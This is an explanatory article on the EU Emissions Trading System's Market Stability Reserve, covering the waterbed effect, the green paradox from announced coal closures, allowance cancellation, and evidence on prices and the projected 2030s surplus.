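In the ten-year example with 90 million allowances banked, companies emit 980 million tonnes in total and the price is €6. Suppose governments subsidise wind farms, which lowers the emissions companies would produce without a cap by 1 million tonnes a year. Companies then have to cut only 10 million tonnes themselves over the ten years, instead of 20 million. The price falls to €3, and total emissions are still 980 million tonnes.

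Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2019), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, measure the effect as the share of a saving that other emitters undo:

*waterbed effect = 1 − (fall in total emissions ÷ fall in emissions at an unchanged allowance price).*

When a plant closes under a fixed cap, increases elsewhere offset 100% of its emissions cut. Under a carbon tax the offset is zero, because the closure doesn't change the tax and so gives nobody else a reason to emit more. Cancelling allowances moved the EU ETS away from 100%, by an amount that depends on the size of the bank and on what companies expect.

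### How cancellation punctures the waterbed

Perino (2018), in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed*, argued that cancellation would let national climate policies reduce total emissions for a while. When a plant closes, its unused allowances stay in the bank and raise the total number of allowances in circulation (TNAC). The reserve then withdraws more allowances from auctions, and the EU cancels them if the reserve is full. The effect is temporary because withdrawals stop once the TNAC falls below 833 million, and after that each tonne of emissions avoided leaves an allowance for someone else to use.

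The size of the puncture depends on how many withdrawals take place after the saving. Suppose one company emits one tonne less while the TNAC is well above 1,096 million. The company keeps its spare allowance, but the first withdrawal takes an extra 0.24 allowances out of auctions. That leaves 0.76 of the original increase in the TNAC, and the next withdrawal takes 24% of it. After *n* withdrawals,

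*share withdrawn = 1 − 0.76ⁿ.*

| Yearly withdrawals after the saving | Share withdrawn at 24% | Share withdrawn at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 12% |
| 3 | 56% | 32% |
| 5 | 75% | 47% |
| 10 | 94% | 72% |

An early saving therefore lowers total emissions more than a late one. *An endogenous emissions cap produces a green paradox* (Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl, 2021) reports Perino's estimate that a tonne saved in 2018 would lower total emissions by 0.4 to 0.8 tonnes. The range was wide because nobody knew how long withdrawals would last. The calculation leaves out any change in the allowance price, which matters a great deal.

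### One for one between 833 and 1,096 million

The smoother 2023 formula makes the puncture larger when the TNAC is between 833 and 1,096 million, because each extra allowance in circulation then adds a whole allowance to the next withdrawal. The TNAC for 2025 was in this range, so if a power station had emitted one tonne less that year, governments would auction one fewer allowance between September 2026 and August 2027.

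If 44% of an older saving is still in the bank when the TNAC enters this range, the reserve withdraws that remainder too. Perino and colleagues point out that the system then responds to national policies as a carbon tax would, until the TNAC drops below 833 million and the waterbed effect returns to 100%.

The response can exceed one for one because successive withdrawals overlap, as Bruninx and Ovaere (2022) explain in *COVID-19, Green Deal and recovery plan permanently change emissions and prices*. A tonne saved in 2025 adds one allowance to the withdrawal that starts in September 2026, but governments complete only a third of that withdrawal by the end of December. The TNAC for 2026 is therefore still two-thirds of an allowance higher than it would have been. If that count is also in the one-for-one range, the next withdrawal removes another two-thirds, for a total of 1.67. Later counts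 then start to correct the excess.

| Consecutive years with the TNAC in the range | Total withdrawn per tonne saved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.85 |

It is uncertain whether the TNAC will be in the range for a second year. Governments withhold 247 million allowances during 2026. If supply before withdrawals again exceeds emissions by about 145 million, as in 2025, the TNAC will end the year at about 921 million. If the excess is less than 57 million, the TNAC will fall below 833 million and the waterbed effect will return in full for anything companies save from then on.

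A withdrawal also becomes a lasting cut only if the reserve is above its cancellation level. In August 2027, the reserve will be above the new level of 700 million unless the EU first cancels the 2026 intake. If it is above that level, an extra withdrawn allowance will mean an extra cancelled one. If the EU cancels the intake first, the extra allowance will stay in the reserve, and a company can eventually use it unless later withdrawals push the reserve above the cancellation level. If a company does use it, the tonne saved in 2025 will be emitted in the 2030s or 2040s.

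### When an announced cut raises total emissions

Companies bank allowances because they expect to need them later. If a government announces that it will close coal plants in ten years, companies expect to need fewer allowances then, so they bank fewer now. The TNAC falls, so the reserve withdraws fewer allowances and the EU cancels fewer. According to Bruninx and Ovaere, Rosendahl (2019) was the first to describe this problem, in *EU ETS and the waterbed effect*. Gerlagh and colleagues call it a green paradox, a name economists already used for climate policies that backfire because people anticipate them.

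A simple numerical version of their two-period model shows how the paradox arises. Without a cap, companies would emit 100 million tonnes in each period. As in the ten-year example, the allowance price rises from zero by €3 for every million tonnes they cut in a period. Governments issue 100 million allowances in the first period and plan to issue 70 million in the second. At the end of the first period, the reserve takes allowances equal to half the bank out of the second-period auctions, and the EU cancels them. There is no interest, so companies that look ahead make the same cut in both periods.

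Call that cut *a*. Companies emit 100 − *a* in the first period, which leaves *a* allowances in the bank and cancels half of *a*. Total emissions have to equal total supply:

*200 − 2a = 170 − a/2, so a = 20.*

The price is €60 and total emissions are 160 million tonnes.

Now suppose a government closes coal plants that would have emitted 15 million tonnes in one of the periods. The table shows the result for different dates and announcements, with all quantities in millions.

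| | Price | Bank | Cancelled | Emissions, period 1 | Emissions, period 2 | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No closures | €60 | 20 | 10 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Closures in period 1 | €45 | 30 | 15 | 70 | 85 | 155 |
| Closures in period 2, announced in period 1 | €30 | 10 | 5 | 90 | 75 | 165 |
| Closures in period 2, without warning | €60, then €15 | 20 | 10 | 80 | 80 | 160 |

Immediate closures lower total emissions by 5 million tonnes, a third of what the plants would have emitted. When the government announces the same closures for the second period, total emissions rise by 5 million tonnes. The news cuts the price from €60 to €30, so companies emit 10 million tonnes more in the first period. This leaves a smaller bank, and 5 million fewer allowances are cancelled as a result. If the second-period closures come as a surprise, total emissions do not change because the reserve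 has already made its withdrawal.

In the general version of the model, each tonne of announced future savings adds

*δ / (η + 1 − δ)*

tonnes to total emissions. Here δ is the share of the bank that the EU cancels, and η measures how steeply the price rises with extra cuts in the first period compared with the second, adjusted for interest. The example has δ = 0.5 and η = 1, which gives one-third. If δ is zero, so is the paradox, and the cap is fixed again.

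The problem is worse in the one-for-one range, which is also where early savings reduce emissions most. If the reserve instead withdraws everything above a bank of 10 million, the result without closures is still a bank of 20 million and 10 million cancelled. But announcing closures worth 6 million tonnes for the second period raises total emissions by 6 million tonnes, while closing those plants immediately lowers them by the same amount.

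This can also happen with thresholds other than the EU's. Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2019) prove in *Endogenous Emission Caps Always Induce a Green Paradox* that whenever supply depends on quantities in this way, there is some reduction in demand that raises total emissions.

By contrast, the reserve exaggerates an announced change in future supply. In the original two-period example, if governments announce 15 million fewer allowances for the second period, companies bank more, the reserve withdraws more, and total emissions fall by 20 million tonnes. If they announce 15 million more, emissions rise by 20 million tonnes. The Commission's July 2026 proposal would raise the cap in the 2030s, and the expectation of that increase could also reduce cancellation while withdrawals continue.

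### Foresight, timing and how long withdrawals last

The paradox arises only if companies look ahead. Gerlagh and colleagues assume perfect foresight, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption, but they expect the mechanism to matter even if foresight is imperfect. The two-period example supports this. If companies plan as though only half the closures will happen, total emissions rise by 2.5 million tonnes instead of 5 million. If they ignore the announcement, emissions do not change. Poor foresight can therefore prevent a late closure from raising emissions, but it cannot make the closure reduce them.

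Few real policies save emissions in only one period. A coal phase-out closes some plants now and others later, so its early savings increase cancellation while its announced later savings reduce it. In the two-period example, the two effects offset each other if half of the 15 million tonnes is saved in each period. Perino and colleagues show that, in general, total emissions fall only if the early share of the savings is larger than the early share of companies' response to a price change. Amending a phase-out so that old plants close sooner and efficient new ones may run for longer can therefore be an unusually effective way to reduce total emissions.

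The answer also depends on when withdrawals end. In the main simulation by Gerlagh and colleagues, withdrawals continue until 2048. Saving one tonne in 2020 lowers total emissions by 0.97 tonnes, while announcing in 2020 that one tonne will be saved in 2048 or later raises them by 0.86 tonnes. With the one-for-one range, Bruninx and Ovaere find that some late savings announced in advance raise emissions by more than two tonnes for each tonne saved.

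Those long periods of withdrawals now look less certain. A closure announced in December 2026 can barely change the TNAC for 2026, because companies have already produced almost all of that year's emissions. It could only affect withdrawals through the TNAC for 2027 or later, and the proposed correction for airlines would lower the 2027 figure by 173 million. If the TNAC is below 833 million by then, the announcement cannot reduce withdrawals. The closure would then leave total emissions unchanged.

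But the July proposal would also lower the threshold every year, which could restart withdrawals. If Graichen and colleagues are right that the bank will mostly stay in the one-for-one range until 2040, companies' expectations about the 2040s could affect withdrawals for more than a decade. This would change total emissions only if the reserve were full enough for allowances to be cancelled.

Models of the reserve can miss this problem completely if they assume the bank doesn't respond to expected policy. In the model by Aïd and colleagues, companies do not change their banking when they expect a new policy, so its support for two fixed thresholds is little help in predicting the effect of announced closures. Aïd and colleagues also observe that the reserve's designers did not consider equilibrium carbon prices, because they wanted the market to set the price. But an announcement about 2035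 changes emissions today through the carbon price.

### Withdrawals that come true because companies expect them

Gerlagh and colleagues show that when withdrawals jump at a threshold, as they did before 2023 once the bank exceeded 833 million allowances, the market can have more than one possible price, each consistent with what companies expect.

In the two-period example without closures, suppose the reserve withdraws half the bank only if the bank exceeds 18 million allowances. If companies expect no withdrawal, they cut 15 million tonnes in each period. The bank is then 15 million, so the reserve withdraws nothing, the price is €45, and total emissions are 170 million tonnes. If companies expect a withdrawal, they cut 20 million tonnes in each period. The bank is then 20 million, so the reserve withdraws 10 million, the price is €60, and total emissions are 160 million tonnes. Either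 expectation proves correct if companies hold it, and nothing about technology or the economy determines which outcome occurs.

In their simulation of the EU ETS, Gerlagh and colleagues found three possible starting prices: €21.0, €21.3 and €21.4. Although the prices are close, the EU would cancel almost 200 million more allowances at the highest than at the lowest, which is about equal to the Netherlands' carbon dioxide emissions in 2019.

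A jump also gives a large trader a reason to push the bank over the threshold. In the example, a trader who expects the €45 outcome could buy enough allowances to raise the price slightly. Other companies would then emit a little less, and the bank would grow. If it passed 18 million, the withdrawal would lift the price towards €60, and the trader could sell at a profit. Gerlagh and colleagues compare this to a speculative attack on a currency, but say the consequences are hard to assess without data. This only works if the bank is already close to the threshold and the trader is large enough to move it. Other investors who noticed would also buy, which would make the allowances more expensive.

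Legislators removed this particular problem by smoothing the formula. If the reserve in the example withdraws only the excess over 18 million, up to half the bank, the €60 outcome disappears and €45 is the only consistent price. Companies that cut 20 million tonnes would trigger a withdrawal of just 2 million, which is too small to support a €60 price.

The release rule still has a jump at 400 million allowances, which the July proposal would remove. If companies expect a release, they have less reason to save allowances, and their extra emissions could push the bank below the threshold.

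### Buying allowances in order to cancel them

People outside the EU ETS can also buy allowances, and several campaign groups, including Carbonkiller in the Netherlands and The Compensators in Germany, have done so to keep companies from using them. Under a fixed cap, each cancelled allowance cuts emissions by one tonne, but with the reserve, the effect depends on when the buyer cancels it.

Reyer Gerlagh and Roweno Heijmans, economists at Tilburg University, calculated in 2019 how the timing of an allowance's cancellation changes its effect on emissions. According to the university's press release, *Manipulation of the carbon emissions system threatens climate targets* (2019), buying one allowance and cancelling it immediately lowers total emissions by only two-fifths of a tonne. The cancelled allowance no longer counts towards the bank, so the reserve withdraws fewer allowances. If the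 buyer holds the allowance for some years before cancelling it, total emissions fall by five-thirds of a tonne.

The two-period example gives the same pattern if outsiders buy 15 million allowances in the first period.

| | Price | TNAC after period 1 (million) | Cancelled through the reserve (million) | Total emissions (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purchase | €60 | 20 | 10 | 160 |
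| Buy and cancel at once | €75 | 10 | 5 | 150 |
| Buy, hold and cancel after the withdrawal | €90 | 30 | 15 | 140 |

The TNAC does not distinguish between an allowance that a campaign group holds and one that a steelmaker is saving. When the group buys allowances, they become scarcer and the price rises, so companies emit less, but the TNAC rises as if the market had more to spare. By waiting, the outsiders cut emissions by 20 million tonnes although they paid for only 15 million. Gerlagh and Heijmans object that regulated companies have to pay for the other 5 million.

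Whether this is a flaw depends on the reserve's purpose. A campaigner who wants lower emissions may welcome a larger cut for each euro spent. But a reserve that withdraws allowances because someone is deliberately keeping others out of use is no longer correcting a surplus.

At least one group, The Compensators, may have considered the timing. Perino's article cites their November 2017 notice that they had temporarily stopped deleting allowances. The European Commission counts only 739,044 allowances cancelled by holders from 2013 to 2025, less than 0.1% of one year's emissions. Nobody publishes how many allowances campaigners are holding to cancel later.

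Immediate cancellation currently removes less than two-fifths of a tonne per allowance. In the one-for-one range, each allowance a holder cancels reduces the next withdrawal by one. If the reserve is full, the EU then cancels one fewer allowance, so the buyer has paid about €80 without reducing emissions. The advantage of waiting also disappears when withdrawals end, because cancelling an allowance then removes one tonne, as it did under the fixed cap.

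### National coal phase-outs

Closing coal plants in one country has an additional complication, because electricity crosses borders. If Germany closes a coal plant, power stations in neighbouring countries may generate more, and their emissions rise even if the allowance price does not change. Perino and colleagues call this internal leakage and combine it with the waterbed effect:

*fall in total emissions = fall at home × (1 − leakage) × (1 − waterbed effect).*

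They estimated the results for several national policies, assuming withdrawals would end in 2030 and the rate would fall to 12%. This gave a waterbed effect of 21% for savings in 2020 and 53% for savings in 2025. The table applies both figures to their leakage estimates.

| Policy | Leakage | Total fall per tonne cut at home in 2020 | Total fall per tonne cut at home in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum carbon price for Dutch power stations | 85% | 0.12 | 0.07 |
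| German coal phase-out | 55% | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Dutch flight tax | 50% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| German support for renewable energy | −50% | 1.19 | 0.71 |

Leakage from renewable energy is negative because new wind and solar farms also replace imported electricity from coal and gas. The figures do not include the effect of announcements on the price, so they are too favourable for plants that Germany has scheduled to close in the 2030s. German law requires the last coal plants to close by 2038, and companies have known this since 2020.

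A government can avoid the waterbed effect by cancelling allowances when it closes a plant. In the two-period example, suppose the government announces closures of 15 million tonnes for the second period and cuts second-period auctions by 15 million at the same time. The lower demand and lower supply offset each other, so the price stays at €60, the bank stays at 20 million, and total emissions fall by the full 15 million tonnes.

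EU law lets governments do this, and Germany wrote such cancellation into its phase-out. According to the Commission's 2026 notice, Germany withheld 514,000 allowances from auction for this reason. The timing of cancellation also matters. In the one-for-one range, the reserve withdraws one fewer allowance for each cancelled allowance that the count leaves out, which offsets the cancellation. Governments can avoid this by cancelling allowances from later auctions, after withdrawals have ended.

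Willner and Perino (2022), in *Beyond Control*, object that society then pays twice, once for closing the plants and once for the cancelled allowances. They would rather cancel allowances alone and let companies find the cheapest cuts. In the two-period example, announcing a cut of 11.25 million allowances in second-period auctions would achieve the same 15 million tonne reduction without closures, but the allowance price would rise to €82.50. Governments may prefer the more expensive combination of closures and cancellation because it keeps the price at €60 for everyone else, or because they want to close coal plants for other reasons, such as cleaner air.

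Willner and Perino recommend adding the price to the rule, as do Gerlagh and colleagues. The present reserve works well in a recession that has already happened, because unused allowances accumulate and raise the TNAC, but it works badly for announced closures, which lower the TNAC. The price falls in both cases, so a rule that withdrew more allowances at lower prices would adjust supply in the right direction each time. If governments in the two-period example refused to sell below €60, the announced closures would lower total emissions by 15 million tonnes, and no one would need to forecast the effect or negotiate a matching cancellation.

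## Checking whether the reserve has worked

According to the European Commission's 2026 notice, the reserve exists to prevent a structural surplus that could keep the EU ETS from giving companies a reason to invest. If it has worked, the surplus should have fallen, and the allowance price should reflect how scarce allowances will become. The name "Market Stability Reserve" also suggests that prices should be steadier. These are separate tests, because a price that triples after a new law may reflect future scarcity very well without being steady.

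### The surplus shrank, and so did the market

The total number of allowances in circulation (TNAC) was 1,655 million at the end of 2018, just before the first withdrawal. By the end of 2025 it had fallen 38%, to 1,023 million. Governments withheld about 2.35 billion allowances from auctions over those seven years. If they hadn't, the surplus would almost certainly have grown.

A reserve that takes allowances out of the count can hardly fail this test. Relative to emissions, though, the surplus is not much smaller than the one that alarmed legislators. It equalled about 94% of a year's emissions when phase 3 began in 2013, and 90% at the end of 2025, or about 75% after the proposed correction for airlines. The comparison is rough because the UK has since left the system and shipping has joined it.

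The allowance price was around €5 in 2013 and averaged €74 in 2025. The bank of unused allowances had a similar relative size in both years, so something other than the current surplus must explain most of the price difference.

### What raised the price

Dwyer reports that the allowance price rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021, to more than €80. The later figures below come from *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026) by ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, and from Gandhi's *Warum ist Strom in Europa so teuer?* (2026), a talk on electricity prices at the German research institute Fraunhofer ISE.

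| Period | Allowance price |
|---|---|
| 2017 | about €8 |
| End of 2018 | about €25 |
| End of 2021 | about €80 |
| 2023, average | €83 |
| 2024, average | €65 |
| 2025, average | €74 |
| January 2026, peak | €90 |
| March 2026, low | €64 |
| September to late November 2026, average | €86 |

The price tripled in 2018, before the reserve had withdrawn any allowances. The TNAC was 1,655 million at both the start and the end of that year. Companies and investors were evidently responding to what they expected the new law to do.

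That law changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much credit the reserve deserves. It doubled the reserve's withdrawal rate and introduced cancellation, but also made the cap fall faster from 2021, by about 48 million allowances a year instead of 38 million. How much supply the faster decline removed depends on how far ahead companies look.

| Years counted | Supply removed by the faster decline in the cap (million allowances) |
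|---|---|
| 2021–2030 | about 560 |
| 2021–2040 | about 2,100 |
| Until the cap reaches zero | about 9,000 |

The EU has cancelled about 3.5 billion allowances through the reserve so far. The reserve was a much larger change than the change to the cap for a company that plans only to 2030, but a smaller one for a company that counts every future allowance. Legislators have since changed how fast the cap declines again, so the later rows show what traders could have calculated in 2018, not what happened.

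Statistical studies approach the question by estimating how much of the variation in the allowance price each factor explains. Maciejowski and Leonelli (2026), in *Tail Dependence in EU Carbon Markets*, summarise several whose results seem to conflict. Lovcha and colleagues (2021) found that commodity markets explain 65–90% of price variation over a business cycle, while speculation dominates short-term movements. Dittmann and colleagues (2025) found that energy markets explained at most 12% of the variation in phase 3 (2013–2020) and less than 1% since. The two results partly concern different timescales. Expensive gas makes power companies burn more coal, which requires more allowances. This can move the allowance price over several years while explaining little of its daily movement.

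Neither kind of study measures how much a reform raised the price. A reform can raise the price a lot while accounting for little of its day-to-day variation. Suppose ordinary news moves the price up or down by 2% a day, and a reform adds 0.3% a day for a hundred trading days while traders work out its consequences. The reform would raise the price by 35% but account for only about 2% of the day-to-day variation.

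Forecasting models have a similar limit. Bastianin, Mirto and colleagues (2024), in *What drives the European carbon market?*, predicted the monthly price from industrial output, energy prices, the weather and demand at auctions. Combining these predictors into one or two common factors gave better forecasts than a wide set of alternatives, including surveys of market experts. This suggests that demand matters, but the model doesn't measure the reserve separately, and the variables that predict the price don't necessarily cause it to change.

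#### Speculation

Terranova and colleagues (2025), also covered in Maciejowski and Leonelli's review, looked for speculative bubbles between 2017 and 2022 and found seven, covering about 10% of trading days. Regulatory announcements had triggered six of them. Their method detects prices that rise at an accelerating rate, which can happen in a bubble but could also happen as traders gradually come to believe in a tighter cap.

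As the first section described, a surplus can depress the price when speculators have to hold it and want a return of 10–15% a year. In 2025, according to ESMA, contracts for delivery in five years cost €88 on average, against €74 for immediate delivery. That is a return of about 3.5% a year, within the 3–5% that banks need for holding allowances.

The positions fit this. Banks and investment firms had on average sold futures for about 423 million more allowances than they had bought. A bank that sells a future can hold an allowance to deliver against it, so it takes little price risk. Companies were the main buyers, with 368 million, and investment funds held only 48 million. So the speculative discount that may have lowered the price in 2012 was probably small by 2025. But the futures curve mostly reflects the cost of financing a hedged allowance, not the return unhedged investors expect.

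Funds can still move the price. According to RiEnergia (2026), an Italian energy publication, their net purchases peaked at 126 million allowances in mid-January 2026 and fell to 33 million by late March, as several governments called for price caps, more supply or a suspension of the market. The price fell 29% from peak to trough. The funds sold almost half as many allowances as the reserve was due to withdraw over the following September to August, but the reserve could not respond because trades do not change the TNAC.

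#### Good news about more supply

Two price rises in 2026 show how hard it is to infer scarcity from the price. In April the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances, which would leave more for the 2030s and should have lowered the price. But S&P Global reported that the proposal helped push prices up because it made traders less nervous about policy. In July the Commission proposed a slower decline in the cap. The price dipped below €77 just before the announcement and was close to €86 five days later.

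Traders had apparently feared something worse. As with the backloading votes, the price reaction reflected how the news differed from what the market already expected. The price therefore responds to the future supply that traders think politicians will allow. An allowance price of €86 is strong evidence that traders expect the cap to bind, but only weak evidence of which part of the law makes it bind.

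### How many allowances the models expected the EU to cancel

Economists can isolate the reserve's effect by simulating the same market with and without it, but their estimates of how many allowances it would cancel differ greatly.

Osorio and colleagues (2021), in *Reviewing the Market Stability Reserve in light of more ambitious EU ETS emission targets*, used a detailed model of power generation and industry to estimate how many allowances the reserve would cancel over the system's lifetime. They estimated 5.1 billion under the rules then in force, 2.6 to 7.9 billion under different reserve settings, and up to 10 billion if the cap declined faster. Bruninx, Ovaere and Delarue (2020), in *The long-term impact of the market stability reserve on the EU emission trading system*, expected more than 10 billion even if the cap was not tightened further, though their result depended heavily on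 other climate policies.

The spread comes largely from how many allowances the simulated companies save. *Raising climate ambition in emissions trading systems* (Quemin 2022) examines companies that plan a limited number of years ahead and move that period forward each year. The ten-year example, which starts with no saved allowances, shows how much this matters.

| Companies' behaviour | Bank after year five (million) | 24% of the bank (million) |
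|---|---|---|
| Plan for all ten years, no required return | 25 | 6.0 |
| Plan for all ten years, 10% return a year | 12 | 2.9 |
| Plan only five years ahead, no required return | 13 | 3.2 |

The cap and the cost of cutting emissions are the same in each row, but the withdrawal after year five is about twice as large when companies are patient and far-sighted. The example ignores any response to the withdrawal. In a model that runs to the 2050s, this difference recurs every year. Assumptions about the price of solar panels or the date of a coal phase-out widen the range further because they change how many allowances companies expect to need.

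The EU had cancelled about 3.5 billion allowances by January 2026, which is consistent with the "over 3 billion" since 2023 in The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026). That is roughly two-thirds of Osorio and colleagues' main estimate. The comparison is imperfect because their total covers several decades and legislators have since changed the rules. But withdrawals may pause after August 2027, when the TNAC could fall below 833 million, and the higher cancellation level will let the reserve keep more of what it takes in. If withdrawals do not resume on a large scale, the final total will be less than 4 billion.

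The highest forecasts would then be far too high, even though the EU tightened the cap after they were published, which should have increased cancellation. Companies may have saved fewer allowances for the distant future than models that assume perfect foresight predict. The new rules could also explain the gap, and nobody has yet separated the two explanations.

Osorio and colleagues found in simulations that withdrawal rates above 12% cancelled few additional allowances but made withdrawals swing up and down. This supports the Commission's July 2026 proposal to halve the rate, and agrees with Graichen and colleagues' finding that keeping it at 24% would make little difference. But neither group simulated a large unexpected surplus.

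### Whether prices became steadier

The evidence that the reserve has reduced price volatility is weaker. ESMA measures volatility as the typical size of daily price changes over the previous 20 days. By this measure, volatility averaged 1.9% in 2023, 2.2% in 2024 and 1.5% in 2025, then rose to a two-year high in early 2026. These figures show no clear trend, and even a clear trend would not show what volatility would have been without the reserve.

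A laboratory experiment can supply that comparison. Charles Holt and William Shobe, economists at the University of Virginia, tested the reserve's basic design before the EU began to use it. In *Price and quantity collars for stabilizing emission allowance prices* (2016), they had participants play companies that needed permits, could bank them, and faced random changes in demand. Some groups traded under a quantity collar like the EU's, which adjusted supply when companies had banked too many or too few permits. Others traded under a price collar, which set a minimum and a maximum price. The price collar was better at limiting price swings and at bringing companies close to the cheapest pattern of emissions cuts.

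Theory would predict this. A quantity collar adjusts supply when the bank of allowances changes, so it can interfere with the banking that smooths prices between mild and harsh years. A price collar intervenes only when the price itself has moved too far.

The experiment cannot establish how large the effect is in Europe, because its participants traded for an afternoon in a simplified market, while power companies employ specialists and hedge years ahead. It is better evidence of how the two designs rank against each other.

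Two reviews of the wider research also find a mixed record. Perino, Willner and colleagues (2022) find in *The European Union Emissions Trading System Market Stability Reserve* that whether the reserve stabilises or destabilises the market depends on the kind of shock. Borghesi and colleagues (2023), in *The Market Stability Reserve in the EU Emissions Trading System*, found that it supported the price during the pandemic, according to Maciejowski and Leonelli. But the reserve also shortens the period over which companies can effectively bank allowances, and it may amplify price swings after unexpected shocks.

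The two-period example from the previous section shows why timing matters. Governments close coal plants that would have emitted 15 million tonnes, either now or in the second period. The table compares the reserve with a fixed cap.

| | Price with a fixed cap | Price with the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| No closures | €45 | €60 |
| Plants close now | €22.50 | €45 |
| Plants close later, announced now | €22.50 | €30 |

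Under the fixed cap, the price falls by €22.50 whether the plants close now or later. With the reserve, it falls by €15 if they close now and by €30 if they close later, because immediate closures increase cancellation and closures announced for later reduce it. The starting price is higher with the reserve, so the €30 fall is 50%, the same percentage as under the fixed cap. In this example, the reserve helps with immediate shocks, but for expected ones it makes no difference in percentage terms and does harm in euro terms.

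The reserve was not designed to remove instability that comes from links to other markets. Maciejowski and Leonelli compared the allowance price with 19 other daily series, including fuels, shares, bonds and currencies, from 2013 to January 2025. The allowance price was peripheral in the network of links between these series on ordinary days, but it was the most closely connected of all on days of extreme movements. Ordinary connections weakened considerably after 2020, while the connections during extreme movements persisted. A crash in another market can therefore still spread to the carbon market, however many allowances are banked.

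### The pandemic and two energy crises

Dwyer reports that the Commission credits the reserve with softening price shocks during the pandemic and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The pandemic is the most favourable test of the reserve, because it reduced emissions immediately. The TNAC rose by 194 million allowances in 2020. If the pandemic caused that whole rise, five withdrawals at 24% would have removed about 145 million of it, and the withdrawal that began in September 2026 would remove the remaining 49 million. The reserve could therefore undo the shock completely, but it needed almost seven years to do so.

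The price recovered within a few months, long before the first of those withdrawals. The reserve could explain this if companies expected it to remove the new surplus and so did not treat the surplus as a lasting increase in supply. But the EU was also preparing a tougher climate target for 2030, and governments were spending heavily to revive the economy. Borghesi and colleagues' favourable verdict is reasonable, but the quick recovery alone does not show how much each of these causes contributed.

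In 2022 the allowance price fell from about €95 to below €60 within two weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Gas prices rose sharply at the same time, which should have made power companies burn more coal and buy more allowances. Berrisch and colleagues (2023), in another study that Maciejowski and Leonelli summarise, found that the correlation between gas and allowance prices dropped from about +0.3 to −0.4. Sellers may have needed cash or feared political intervention, but the sale had nothing to do with the number of banked allowances.

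The reserve continued to withdraw allowances through the crisis, taking in 348 million from September 2022 to August 2023. Meanwhile, governments decided to bring other auctions forward and hold fewer later. They planned to raise €20 billion this way between 2023 and 2026 for a programme to replace Russian fuel. At the average 2025 price, that is about 270 million allowances, or roughly a year's withdrawal. Backloading had postponed auctions, and this plan did the reverse. It shows that the reserve's rule did not stop governments from changing auction volumes for other purposes.

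Gas prices surged again in 2026 amid conflict in the Middle East. In October they passed €100 for the first time since 2022, according to Euronews' *European gas price crosses €100 for first time since 2022 crisis* (2026). Allowances barely joined in. Gandhi compares the autumn averages and estimates what it costs a gas power station to generate one megawatt-hour:

*cost = 2 × gas price + 0.4 × allowance price.*

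| Autumn average | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gas (€ per megawatt-hour) | 33 | 84 |
| Allowance (€ per tonne) | 78 | 86 |
| German electricity (€ per megawatt-hour) | 87 | 178 |

The gas price added €102 to the cost of a megawatt-hour, and the allowance price added about €3. Carbon therefore accounted for almost none of the increase, though it remained a cost that governments could influence.

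The reserve probably did not cause this calm. Its withdrawals were based on the size of the bank on 31 December 2025, and the gas price could not change them before September 2027. ESMA describes two effects that may have offset each other. Expensive gas raises short-term demand for allowances by increasing the use of coal, and lowers long-term demand by speeding up the move to renewable energy. RiEnergia concludes that the allowance price had largely stopped following the gas price and was following political news instead. In April, by contrast, S&P Global had expected supply and demand to matter more than policy.

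The largest price swing of 2026 came in the first quarter, when politicians attacked the emissions trading system. The reserve cannot steady the price against that kind of shock, and negotiations over the reserve's rules added to the uncertainty.

The Commission's praise and the laboratory result are more compatible than they seem, because a reserve can keep a recession from depressing the price for years, which matters to a company choosing a furnace, and still do little about price swings within a given month. In both the simulations and the price record, the expected loss of future supply raises prices today. But they differ on how far ahead companies look, which makes the 2030s hard to predict.

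### A projected surplus in 2031–2040

Graichen and colleagues set possible supply under the July 2026 proposal against the emissions that the EU's climate targets allow.

| 2031–2040 | Million allowances |
|---|---|
| Cap under current law | 3,500 |
| Slower decline in the cap | 1,600 |
| Extra allowances sold to pay for carbon removal | 250 |
| Investment Booster, a fund for cleaner industry | 400 |
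| Surplus in the market at the end of 2030 | 600 |
| Allowances left in reserves | 1,000 |
| Total supply | about 7,300 |
| Emissions on the target path | about 5,400 |

Supply exceeds emissions by 35%. The surplus comes almost entirely from stocks of allowances, since the higher cap and the removal allowances together total 5,350 million, about the same as emissions. RiEnergia notes that the Investment Booster also draws on existing reserves, which is one reason traders welcomed the July proposal.

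Graichen and colleagues point out that not everything in the reserve would return to the market. In their simulation, companies and traders hold about 600 million allowances in 2040 and the reserve holds about 1.3 billion, which together make up the entire 1.9 billion by which supply exceeds emissions. The reserve would hold most of the surplus through the 2030s and carry it into the 2040s. Together, the two stocks would exceed the 1.7 billion tonnes of emissions that the scenario allows for the whole of that decade.

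The calculation assumes that legislators adopt the Commission's proposals in full, except for the inclusion of waste incineration, and that cancellation ends on 1 January 2027. Parliament and the governments have since kept cancellation for allowances in the reserve above 700 million. Under that rule, the EU would cancel up to 600 million of the 1.3 billion allowances in the reserve. The excess over 2031–2040 would shrink to about 1.3 billion, or 24% of emissions, and the stocks left for the 2040s would no longer cover the whole decade.

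The emissions path matters more. It comes from the Commission's analysis of the 2040 target and does not respond to the allowance price. If allowances were as plentiful as the total suggests, the price would fall and companies would emit more, using up part of the surplus. Graichen and colleagues warn that emissions in 2040 could be twice the cap if the stocks outside the reserve gradually entered the market.

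Price forecasts are much less alarming and don't show a collapse like the one in 2013. A model by the consultancy ClearBlue Markets, cited by RiEnergia, projects that the price will rise to €138.50 under the proposal, only €7 less than under the current rules. Graichen and colleagues' own estimates of auction revenue imply a price of about €135 in 2036–2040 under the proposal, compared with about €150 under current law.

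These figures are compatible if companies save allowances for the 2040s and the reserve keeps much of the rest. They are much harder to reconcile if companies look only a few years ahead, or if governments release the stored allowances once prices pass €100.

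## Keeping the rule in force

Forecasts for the 2030s depend on what legislators do to the reserve's rules, which they have changed often. They adopted the reserve in October 2015 so that supply could be adjusted each year without a new negotiation. They changed its rules before it started operating, then twice in 2023 and again in 2026, and they are now negotiating a larger revision. A bill to create or change the reserve has been before the European Parliament and the Council, where governments vote, for more than half the time since January 2014.

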